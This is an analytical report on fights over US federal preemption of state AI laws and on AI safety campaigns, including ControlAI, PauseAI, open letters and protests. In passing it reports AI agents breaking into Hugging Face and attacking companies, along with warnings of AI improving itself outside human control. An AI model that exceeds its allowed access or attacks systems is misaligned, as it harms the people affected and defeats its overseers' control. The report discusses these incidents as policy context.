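| 5 June | Senate Commerce Committee ties the ban to broadband money; Anthropic's Dario Amodei opposes it in the New York Times |
| 27 June | 17 Republican governors write to congressional leaders against it |
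| 29 June | Senators Marsha Blackburn and Ted Cruz agree on a five-year version |
| 30 June | Blackburn abandons the agreement |
| 1 July | Senate removes the ban, 99–1 |

Greene, a populist Republican from Georgia, said she hadn't known about the ban when she voted for the bill and would vote no if it came back from the Senate with the ban intact. The House had passed the bill by one vote, so Republican leaders had to take her threat seriously.

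In the Senate, a reconciliation bill may contain only budget measures. Cruz, who chaired the Commerce Committee, therefore tied the ban to $500 million of new broadband grants, according to Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'*. Some Republicans who already valued their own states' AI laws now had another reason to object, because they also feared for popular internet grants, Axios' *Senate strips AI moratorium* (2025) reported.

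### How the compromise collapsed

Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had argued that the ban would undermine state laws on privacy and children's safety online. Her deal with Cruz halved the ban's length and exempted some state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate Nixes State AI Enforcement Moratorium, For Now*. The exemptions covered child sexual abuse material, children's online safety and deceptive practices, but only for laws that did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. A company could have used that phrase to challenge almost any of those laws.

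Steve Bannon also attacked the five-year version, because he thought five years would give the companies all the time they needed. By the end of 30 June, Blackburn had joined Democrat Maria Cantwell and Republican Susan Collins in sponsoring an amendment to remove the ban entirely (EPIC, *Senate Overwhelmingly Votes to Strike AI State Law Moratorium*, 2025). She told the Senate that the states were the ones protecting children online and "our entertainers" (PBS News, *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*). Her state, Tennessee, has a large music industry and had passed a law in 2024 against using AI to imitate musicians' voices.

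Her later conduct suggests that she meant it. In March 2026 she published her own draft of a federal AI law, which would override state laws only where they conflicted with it. The draft included a bill on children's online safety and another on the unauthorised use of people's voices and likenesses, according to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*. She evidently objected to overriding state protections without replacing them, a narrower objection than many of her allies had.

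### Who was necessary

Removing the ban took 51 votes. If all 47 senators in the Democratic caucus voted for removal, the ban's opponents needed four of the 53 Republicans. Collins co-sponsored the amendment, and Josh Hawley of Missouri had opposed the ban for weeks. Blackburn's vote would leave them one short, not counting Republicans who had only expressed doubts.

Blackburn is therefore the actor most likely to have been necessary. Andrews reports in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the amended ban had momentum until Blackburn backed out. Still, another Republican might have supplied the missing vote. The Democrats were also necessary, but their position had not changed, so it can't explain what happened over the last weekend.

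The governors' letter went out two days before Blackburn made her deal and did not prevent it. But the letter may have made the deal easier to abandon, since a Republican senator who sided with 17 Republican governors could hardly be accused of helping the other party. The attorneys general and state legislators, who had been objecting since May, gave her similar political protection. Together, these officials probably mattered more than any single advocacy group.

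There is less evidence that AI safety groups had influence. WPLN reported that safety advocates, along with state and local lawmakers, called the ban a gift to an industry trying to avoid accountability. But Blackburn cited children and entertainers as her reasons for opposing it. The consumer group Public Citizen later listed social conservatives, parents' rights groups, medical professionals and child protection groups as members of the alliance that had beaten the ban, but not AI safety groups. Public Citizen may have overlooked them, and safety advocates may have briefed some of the people it named. Still, a coalition this broad would probably have formed without AI safety groups.

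Unions are also hard to credit with winning a particular vote. Newser's *Big Bill's AI Regulatory Ban Was Shot Down 99-1* reports that after losing, Cruz blamed a teachers' union leader, China, California's governor and "radical left-wing groups". He left out all the Republican officials who had opposed him, so his list is poor evidence of who beat him.

The 99–1 vote to remove the ban is a bad measure of how many senators had opposed it, since Cruz himself voted for removal. He had already withdrawn the compromise, and after that a senator who voted to keep the ban would have annoyed governors at home and gained nothing. Only Thom Tillis, a Republican who had just decided not to seek re-election, voted to keep it. A vote on the five-year version would have measured opposition much better, but the Senate never held one.

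Senators had voted at least 45 times on the budget bill by that point in the night, and Blackburn's amendment was the only amendment they had passed, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Republican leaders had kept their members together on the other votes.

### Orders, lawsuits and a letter to Utah

On 18 November 2025, less than five months after the vote, Trump asked Republicans to put a ban on state AI laws in the annual defence bill or pass it separately. Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said they were considering the defence bill, which many lawmakers treat as must-pass. Public Citizen's JB Branch replied that Congress should instead set national protections "as a regulatory floor", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025). Leaders left the ban out of the bill in early December.

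Trump then acted alone, signing Executive Order 14365 on 11 December. It revived Cruz's threat to withhold broadband money and called for a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" was to challenge state AI laws. The order's effect depended on judges agreeing with the task force or states backing down. By late November 2026, no court had endorsed the administration's case against state AI laws.

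Private pressure from the White House may have achieved more in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, wrote HB 286, which would have required safety plans and incident reports from large frontier developers and given whistleblowers a right to sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. On 12 February 2026, a White House office wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Fiefia later beat a sitting state senator in a June primary with 69.5% of the vote.

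The letter was an insider tactic used against an AI safety bill, and it was helped by the fact that Utah's legislative leaders belong to the president's party. Connecticut's governor, who signed his state's AI law, is a Democrat and did not have that reason to listen to the president.

In its legislative framework of 20 March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", but the framework had no legal force. On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, voted 2–0 to seek comments on a proposed policy statement. The statement relied on implied preemption, the doctrine that a state law gives way if it conflicts with federal law, even if Congress never expressly said so. Broadband Breakfast reports that the proposal described a law like Colorado's AI Act as preempted to the extent of any such conflict. Colorado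 had replaced that law by then.

EPIC, a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency had no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement mainly announces how an agency interprets the law, and a court could interpret it differently. But the FTC's proposed statement could still discourage state legislators from risking a conflict with the federal government.

### From a three-year freeze to a federal floor

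The 2025 ban had offered states nothing in return for the powers they would lose. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an exchange in a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks and undergo outside audits twice a year, and it would have barred states from regulating the development of AI models for three years (Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026)).

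Accounts differed on whether the draft would override state frontier laws. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* said the draft would not override laws such as the one Illinois had just passed. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" those laws. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) pointed out that the text did not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

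Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, was already running advertisements in Massachusetts against Trahan's position when the draft came out. Its president, Brad Carson, called preemption a "generational mistake". The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but opposed the freeze. Hendrix reports in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) that Public Citizen, the policy group Public Knowledge and the AFL-CIO, the main US union federation, criticised the preemption clause, while two technology trade associations supported the draft. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers wrote to Congress asking it to remove the clause. They were 104 Democrats, 98 Republicans and one independent, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026).

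The sponsors introduced the frontier safety part separately on 23 July, as the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with a narrower override.

| Version | State rules it would displace | State rules it would leave |
|---|---|---|
| Discussion draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on developing AI models, for three years | Rules on using AI; general laws such as those on privacy and civil rights |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | New duties on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting | General laws; rules on using AI, protecting minors and state purchasing |
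| Trahan's outline, November 2026 | Rules less protective than the bill | Rules more protective than the bill |

Whitford (2026), in *AI transparency bill introduced in US House with narrowed preemption*, attributes the July change to feedback from early critics. Some critics then changed sides. Nat Purser of AVERI, which promotes outside audits of AI, had concerns about the June draft but later welcomed the bill's "narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions" in a statement carried by Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge also became a supporter, and Trahan said her office had worked with the group to address its criticisms, according to a second release on Capitol Releases. Her office chose which endorsements to publish, but the critics' change of position was real.

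This is stronger evidence of influence on a text than anything from the 2025 fight, because dated versions exist from before and after the objections, the critics identified the clause they disliked, and the sponsors credit the critics with the change. It does not separate the effect of private talks from that of the advertisements and letters, which pressured the same office in the same weeks.

Critics won only part of what they wanted in July. The override covered fewer subjects, but it may have been permanent, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office does not include the three-year limit. The bill would bar "new substantive obligations", but the word "new" could mislead, because the summary names California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as the kind of law the bill targeted, and legislatures had already passed all three.

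But parts of the bill are stricter than SB 53. It would require annual audits of large developers and reports of any theft of model weights, both of which California's lawmakers had cut from their bill. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation, and state attorneys general could opt in to enforce them.

The Commerce secretary could also suspend a model, initially for up to 45 days, if it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, makes this the only way for federal officials to restrict a model on those grounds, and a final order would need written findings that a court could review. Under such a law, Commerce would have found it harder to suspend Claude Fable 5 without publishing its evidence, unless it claimed to be acting on other grounds.

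On 19 November 2026, Trahan published an outline that turned the override into floor preemption. The Democrats had won Congress 16 days earlier, which is the most likely reason for the timing. Axios had predicted in June that a Democratic House would prefer the party's own framework to Trahan's bipartisan one. Critics had been asking for a floor since at least the previous November, so they supplied the idea, but they had not persuaded the sponsors to adopt it in July.

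### The arguments over one national standard

Companies say that different state laws slow them down and help China catch up. Matt Schruers of CCIA, the trade group that fought Connecticut's law, gave examples at a debate on 1 December 2026 (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He said that some states require websites to check users' ages but restrict the personal information sites can use to do so. He also said that states may define AI products differently, and that small firms may withdraw from a state if they cannot afford to comply.

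CCIA's economist has also estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue he expects from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast notes that the estimate is based on CCIA's own assumptions.

Fiefia replied for the states that they had acted because Congress had not, and that their experiments give federal lawmakers something to copy. He attacked the idea of a three-year freeze, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI." But he accepted that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines. That is a large concession, since the FRONTIER Act covers these risks and his own bill partly addressed them.

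Schruers is right that contradictory rules are a burden, but his best example, the conflict over age checks, doesn't support preempting frontier laws. That conflict would remain under the FRONTIER Act, which would leave state laws protecting minors in place. Frontier laws are also more alike than most. SB 53 and HB 286 both use the FRONTIER Act's threshold of 10^26 operations and put their heaviest duties on companies with revenue of at least about $500 million. These companies can afford to file similar reports in several states, and small businesses don't have to file them.

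The industry's stronger argument is that more states will pass laws, and those laws may not stay so similar. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a think tank sceptical of technology regulation, warned in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026) that "the longer you wait, the harder it gets to do preemption". A federal floor would not solve this, because companies would have to follow the federal rules plus any stricter state ones, and somebody would have to decide which rules count as stricter. That could be unclear if, for example, a state demanded faster incident reports than the federal law but set lower fines.

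### Blocking a ban and passing a law

Members of the 2025 coalition only had to agree on opposing federal override and didn't have to support each other's bills. Musicians wanted control of their voices, governors wanted to keep their powers and grants, and AI safety groups wanted rules for a few developers. The coalition was also defending existing policy, which is usually easier than changing it.

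Passing a federal law has been much slower. Obernolte and Trahan split most of their June draft into 11 bills, and *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none had reached the House floor by 17 September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties by 18 November. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress starts in January has to start over, and the new Democratic majorities are too small to overcome a Senate filibuster or a presidential veto by themselves. At the December debate, neither Fiefia nor Alan Butler of EPIC expected a comprehensive law within a year, and Schruers doubted that anything Congress passed would be comprehensive.

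The successful defence improved the advocates' bargaining position. In 2025 Congress considered an override with no federal safety rules attached, but a year later the leading House proposal included audits, incident reports and emergency powers. Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district includes much of Silicon Valley, said at the September conference where Obernolte spoke that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing.

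But the main thing companies would get for accepting those duties is a single national standard, and a floor takes that away. In July, when the bill would still have overridden state laws, Trahan's office published praise from nine organisations, and CCIA was not among them. Trahan now has to win votes for a version that gives CCIA's members even less reason to support it.

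## Open letters, protests and campaigns aimed at lawmakers

The alliance that stopped Congress from overriding state AI laws was defending existing rules. Most public campaigns by AI safety groups have asked for something harder to win, such as a halt to frontier AI development or a ban on superintelligence (AI that far exceeds human abilities). No national government had agreed to either by early December 2026. But the campaigns attracted well-known supporters, and in September 2026 lawmakers in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence.

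| Campaign | Attention | Elite endorsement | Policy change | Company behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI on Google's safety reporting, 2025 | About 60 protesters; some press | 60 British lawmakers | None | Google's later reports came sooner, for several possible reasons |
| Hunger strikes, September 2025 | International press | None | None | No company made the promise strikers wanted |
| MIRI's book, September 2025 | Bestseller | Senator Bernie Sanders met the authors | None; Sanders later proposed a ban | None |
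| Statement on superintelligence, October 2025 | More than 100,000 signatures | Scientists, former officials, celebrities | None | None |
| ControlAI in Britain, from December 2024 | Over 10,000 emails to politicians | 125 lawmakers by May 2026 | None; allies proposed a ban and a shutdown power | None |
| Marches in London and San Francisco, early 2026 | A couple of hundred people at most in each | Little outside the movement | None | None |
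| "Pacing the Frontier" letter, July 2026 | Public letter by AI company employees | Anthropic's chief executive later used similar words | None | Pledges in September, after serious incidents |

### Protests outside AI companies

In May 2024, a week before the Seoul summit, PauseAI held protests in about a dozen countries to demand an international pause. Around 20 people came to the London protest. The governments in Seoul did not discuss a pause in either of their declarations. Stop AI, a smaller group in San Francisco, wants a permanent ban and is willing to break the law nonviolently. Its members blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices, and police arrested several of them.

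Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI's US branch, blamed the low turnout on the movement's members. People who really understand AI safety "tend to not like protesting", she said in a podcast interview that Transformer quotes.

PauseAI's British branch had more success with a narrower demand. Google had promised in Seoul to be open about how it tested its models, but in March 2025 it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a safety report. It published a short one about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. In June about 60 protesters staged a mock trial of the company outside Google DeepMind's London office. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter organised by PauseAI that accused Google of breaking its promise. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

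The fuller report came out before both the protest and the letter, so it can't have been a response to either. When Google launched Gemini 3 Pro that November, it published a safety report with it, as the campaign wanted. But seven weeks earlier California had enacted SB 53, which from January 2026 would require large developers to publish such reports when they released a model. The law gave Google a stronger reason to change than the letter, which carried no penalty. The campaign may still have helped by showing Google that politicians had noticed a missing document.

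In September 2025, hunger strikers asked Anthropic and Google DeepMind for more, and neither company agreed. Guido Reichstadter, an activist with Stop AI, fasted for about a month outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco and demanded that the company stop developing more powerful AI. Michaël Trazzi fasted for a week outside Google DeepMind and wanted its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that he would halt frontier development if the other leading companies did.

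Four months later, an interviewer at Davos asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country agreed to one, and he said he thought so. This is close to what Trazzi had demanded. But Hassabis was answering a journalist's question, and it is easy to promise something that depends on everyone else agreeing.

Trazzi later organised Stop the AI Race, a march in San Francisco in March 2026 that asked all the companies' leaders for the same conditional promise. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* estimates the crowd at a few dozen to a couple of hundred. On 28 February, a couple of hundred people marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind in a protest organised by PauseAI and a group called Pull the Plug. The organisers billed it as the largest protest of its kind so far. By comparison, British climate campaigns of the past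 two decades could bring tens of thousands onto the streets.

### From a pause to a ban

The 2023 pause letter had asked for six months. By late 2025 the best-known appeals were asking for much more.

In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a New York Times bestseller that argues for an international treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. In October, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. Its signatories ranged from Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio to Steve Bannon, Prince Harry and Susan Rice, Barack Obama's former national security adviser. That range made the idea harder to dismiss as partisan. But signatories did not have to say how governments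 would enforce a ban or what they themselves would give up to get one.

Yudkowsky and Soares met Bernie Sanders at MIRI's offices in February 2026, according to Transformer. In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that would ban superintelligence permanently, pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules, and require companies to get federal approval before deploying advanced systems. Some violations would carry up to 20 years in prison. The bill defines superintelligence to include any system able to plan and carry out "the destruction or disempowerment of humanity", according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

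The meeting came before the bill, so MIRI could have influenced it, and the definition reads like something MIRI would want. But Sanders had already discussed AI's dangers in public with Hinton in November 2025, so MIRI did not introduce him to the subject. MIRI more plausibly affected the bill's content than the senator's decision to write one, though only dated drafts could confirm that. The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress, and it will lapse in January 2027 unless its sponsors reintroduce it.

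### ControlAI's briefings

ControlAI spends much less of its effort on crowds. It contacts lawmakers one at a time, usually without an introduction, briefs them on the risk of extinction from AI and asks them to sign a public statement. It then encourages signatories to speak out and act in Parliament. The group calls this the Direct Institutional Plan.

ControlAI's campaign began in December 2024 with no parliamentary contacts and about three full-time advisers doing outreach to British politicians. By 5 May 2026 it had held more than 160 meetings and won the support of 125 legislators, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*. Of these, 93 sat in Westminster, split almost evenly between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. lgonza belongs to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded,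 and discloses this conflict of interest.

About 48.5% of politicians who had not already backed the campaign signed after a meeting. Even if all 160 meetings had been with such politicians, that rate would have produced only about 78 signatures:

160 × 0.485 ≈ 78

So at least about 47 of the 125 probably signed without being persuaded in a meeting, for instance by email or before the briefing started. The group's mailing list accounts for few of these signatures. British subscribers sent politicians more than 10,000 emails, and lgonza credits them with five to ten signatures, at best one per thousand emails.

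Recruitment also slowed, probably because the lawmakers who were easiest to persuade had signed first. ControlAI announced its hundredth supporter in December 2025, and its founder, Andrea Miotti, said that "more are joining every week", according to California Insider's *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI*. The first 100 took a year, about eight a month, but the next 25 took almost five months, about five a month. At the end of July, Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, still gave the total as "more than 125".

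lgonza compares the campaign with eight others in Britain and places its recruitment speed "at or near the top". The comparison is useful but flatters ControlAI. Zero Hour, which campaigns for a climate and nature bill, won over 246 MPs and peers in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's rate was about 94 a year if every legislature counts, but about 70 a year for Westminster alone. The People's Pledge, which wanted a referendum on EU membership, signed up 87 MPs in about 12 months. ControlAI had roughly 47 MPs after 16. The People's Pledge had the advantages of a wealthy chairman, a friendly press and a cause that most voters already supported, while ControlAI was asking politicians to worry about something that most of them had never heard of.

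### How much a signature costs

Signing ControlAI's statement takes a lawmaker a few minutes, and its wording suggests a smaller commitment than the "high" rating lgonza gives the request. That rating covers requests such as publicly backing specific legislation, which can put a career at risk. The statement repeats the 2023 warning about extinction, adds that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security", and asks Britain to deliver on its promise of binding rules for the most powerful AI. Labour made that promise in its manifesto, so a Labour MP who signed was asking the government to keep it.

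The statement also did not mention a ban. ControlAI writes in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* that it used the campaign to build awareness first and then moved its conversations towards a prohibition. A better test of the campaign's supporters came in September 2026, when ControlAI published a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a ban. More than 70 MPs and peers signed, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, according to Stan (2026) in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. That is a good result for a much harder request, though it came after a summer of alarming incidents, and some signatories may have been new to the campaign.

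Supporters also want different things. Baroness Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Ahmed that success would mean formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in British AI. She worried that Britain was being left behind. A government could provide that investment without restricting any AI models.

Politicians' signatures can be worth collecting even if they commit the signers to almost nothing. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask campaign got 412 MPs to sign a parliamentary motion of this kind on climate change, and Parliament passed the Climate Change Act in 2008, three and a half years after the campaign started. But Friends of the Earth also had around 200,000 people writing to their MPs and a coalition of more than 100 organisations, so ministers could tell from the signatures how many voters might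 care. ControlAI's signatures mostly show how many politicians agreed after hearing the argument, which ministers can more safely ignore.

### Two debates, two amendments and a bill

ControlAI credits its work with two debates in the House of Lords. In one, on 8 January 2026, a peer urged the government to recognise superintelligence as an extinction threat, prevent its development in Britain and champion an international ban, demands that closely match ControlAI's (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 8th January 2026*, 2026). In February, Berger asked what the government expected from superintelligence. Lord Leong, replying for the government, said some experts thought AI could exceed human abilities by 2030 and pointed to the work of the AI Security Institute (Parallel Parliament, *Tuesday 3rd February 2026*, 2026). The campaign had put the subject on the Lords' agenda, but ministers responded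 by describing existing work.

In March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel tabled new clause 12, an amendment to the government's cybersecurity bill that he had drafted with ControlAI's help. The text, given in ControlAI's *Alex Sobel's amendment*, would have let ministers acquire the power to shut down data centres, or the AI systems running in them, in an emergency. Eleven MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. lgonza calls this the first time Parliament had "considered" binding powers framed around catastrophic AI risk, but also writes in the same sentence that the Commons had not yet considered the amendment.

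The Commons does not seem to have voted on it. Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) lists three votes on amendments on 16 June, including those on new clauses 13 and 14, and Beyond the Vote's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Remaining Stages* (2026) records another on Amendment 3. Sobel had also co-sponsored Amendment 3, which was on a different subject, and 162 MPs voted for it.

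In September, the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones, whom ControlAI lists among its supporters, revived the idea by tabling an emergency "kill switch" in the Lords. The government rejected it within weeks. A spokesperson said Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking a model at home would not stop people from developing or misusing it elsewhere (LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026)). This objection is fair for a model running abroad, but weaker for an AI system attacking hospitals from a data centre in Britain, the kind of case Sobel's clause was written for.

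Sobel introduced ControlAI's full bill on 8 September, before the government rejected the kill switch. He used the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law. According to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, the bill defines superintelligence by its ability to "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the people in authority. It would create criminal offences, let the government restrict work leading towards such systems, and oblige ministers to seek a global ban. ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* was online in draft by May, two months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so ControlAI had a proposal ready when the incidents made Parliament pay attention, as Kingdon would have advised.

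Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government refused to support the bill but left room for narrower measures on national security. Parliament listed the bill's second reading for 13 November. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains that MPs often introduce bills like this to put pressure on ministers.

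In October, the government tabled its own amendment to the cybersecurity bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes a measure to find out how AI-related security incidents happen and stop them from recurring. Sobel's clause had also called for a report on the causes of AI emergencies. This overlap isn't evidence that ControlAI wrote government policy, because any government that had just watched AI agents attack real companies would want to know why. The AI minister had given Parliament an account of those incidents the day before Sobel introduced his bill (Narayan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence update*).

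### The prime minister's warning

On 30 November, Burnham told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching "a dangerous tipping point" at which it could improve itself without human direction. He promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20, a group of large economies, in 2027, and to seek an agreement there called the Manchester Compact. The September letter had asked him to use the G20 presidency to pursue a treaty, so the timing is consistent with the campaign having influenced him.

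Burnham gave a different explanation. He cited a letter from the AI Security Institute warning that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it, and he had just spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind (10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*). The work and pensions ministry had also been attacked the week before, and The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports his claim that November had seen more AI-assisted cyberattacks than the previous six months combined. The G20 is the obvious place for its incoming president to seek an agreement, so he might have done so even without a letter from 70 lawmakers. His four guardrails cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit, but do not include a ban.

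The institute that convinced Burnham, or at least gave him something to quote, owes more to insiders than to campaigners. ControlAI had also briefed the prime minister's office, but before May, while Keir Starmer was prime minister. Industry had far greater access to ministers throughout. lgonza found at least 530 ministerial meetings about AI with AI companies or their allies between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Politicians who had heard from ControlAI may have made Burnham's warning easier to deliver, since he was speaking to a Parliament that had already debated the subject, but this effect on the agenda is hard to prove.

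### What campaigners' counts leave out

ControlAI is unusually open about its numbers. Andrea (2026) reports in *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* that by March 2026 the group had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States. These figures measure its staff's effort, since a briefing counts the same whether the lawmaker changed her mind, already agreed, or soon forgot the meeting. Politicians who accept an invitation from an unknown group are also likely to be worried about AI already, so a high rate of signing partly reflects who agreed to meet.

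Press coverage has similar problems. Editors choose stories for their novelty, and a hunger strike can get coverage without reaching anyone who can change a company's plans. Coverage is also an unreliable guide to turnout. Transformer found AI-generated articles about the San Francisco march with images of a dense crowd and a banner reading "SAVE OUR JOBS", but the actual march was small and mostly concerned with superintelligence.

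ControlAI could get better evidence of its influence with little extra effort. It can't meet every lawmaker at once, so it could choose at random whom to meet first and then, before meeting the rest, compare what the two groups said, signed and voted for. Without such a comparison, the most informative evidence is specific, such as a clause that appears in a bill after a briefing and nowhere else.

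ControlAI claims that its work led to a series of Canadian parliamentary hearings on AI risk. The public witness list includes two ControlAI staff and people from MIRI and the Future of Life Institute, so the committee heard the campaign's case whether or not ControlAI prompted the hearings. More than 30 Canadian MPs and senators later backed a call for an international ban, according to AI Governance Tracker's *Cross-party MPs and senators back ControlAI campaign to prohibit superintelligent AI*.

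### Company employees speak in public

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter about the speed of AI development. They were insiders using an outsider strategy. People whose pay depends on an industry have little to gain from calling it dangerous, so their warnings deserve more weight than those of rivals or campaigners. However, these employees chose to take part, so they may not represent their colleagues.

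Amodei titled his September call for a slowdown "We Must Pace the Frontier", and Altman said he agreed. The title shares wording with the employees' letter, which suggests that the letter and the executives' position were connected. It is unclear which influenced the other, since both could have come from months of conversations inside the companies. The Hugging Face breach, which became public in the same month as the letter, better explains why the executives acted when they did. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump resisted calls for more oversight even when they came from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

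Individual employees got a quicker reaction in Britain. In September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the companies were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, responded that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. That week Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI and invited MPs of all parties to join the discussion, according to LBC. His government then rejected the kill switch.

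Current employees also endorsed Sanders's bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that "we shouldn't be playing such games" with superintelligence. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, called an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path. Few outside campaigners could have given the bill that kind of credibility, but the endorsements did not help it win the Republican votes it needed.

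### The attack on Sam Altman's home

Between 3 and 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's house in San Francisco. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. His backpack reportedly contained a manifesto listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over about two years. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people for shooting at the house. The two reportedly had no connection with the man, and police released them while the investigation continued. These details come from Transformer's account soon after the attack.

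PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment". Posting on an open server does not make someone a member of a group. PauseAI already banned illegal acts in its campaigns. Both PauseAI and Stop AI had also condemned violence in November 2025, when OpenAI locked down its offices over a threat that a senior Stop AI activist had allegedly made.

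Some groups had been strict about language before the attack. The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a former television producer, to lead its public engagement. It parted ways with him just over two weeks later, when clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to burn down the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had been describing how the public might react.

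People disagree about what the attack shows. Some argue that warnings of extinction will push a few people to violence, since a person who believes them may think almost anything is justified. Transformer replies that decades of frightening messages about the climate have not produced attacks of that scale on oil executives, and suggests that organised politics gives angry people a better alternative. One attack can't settle the argument, especially when the suspect's motives have not been tested at trial.

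No one has published a good measurement of the attack's effect on support for AI safety. Strangers on Reddit and Instagram cheered it, but people who comment on a crime online are not a representative sample of the public. An NBC News poll that Transformer cites found AI less popular on balance than the US immigration enforcement agency, ICE, but that finding doesn't measure what voters thought of the attack. There was no obvious retreat among politicians. ControlAI reported its 125 British supporters 25 days after the attack, and Sanders and Casar introduced their bill that September.

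## Surveys and experiments on public opinion

Many AI safety campaigners hope to change public opinion and expect politicians to follow. Polls can show whether opinion has moved only if pollsters keep asking the same question, because a change in wording can shift answers more than a year of news does.

Since 2021, the Pew Research Center has asked Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Its *Democrats are now more worried than Republicans about AI* (2026) reports the results by party, counting independents under the party they lean towards.

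| Fieldwork | Adults surveyed | More concerned than excited | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 10,260 | 37% | 45% | 31% |
| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | 45% | 31% |
| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | 59% | 46% |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | 55% | 46% |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | 50% | 51% |
| June 2026 | 3,488 | 52% | 49% | 56% |

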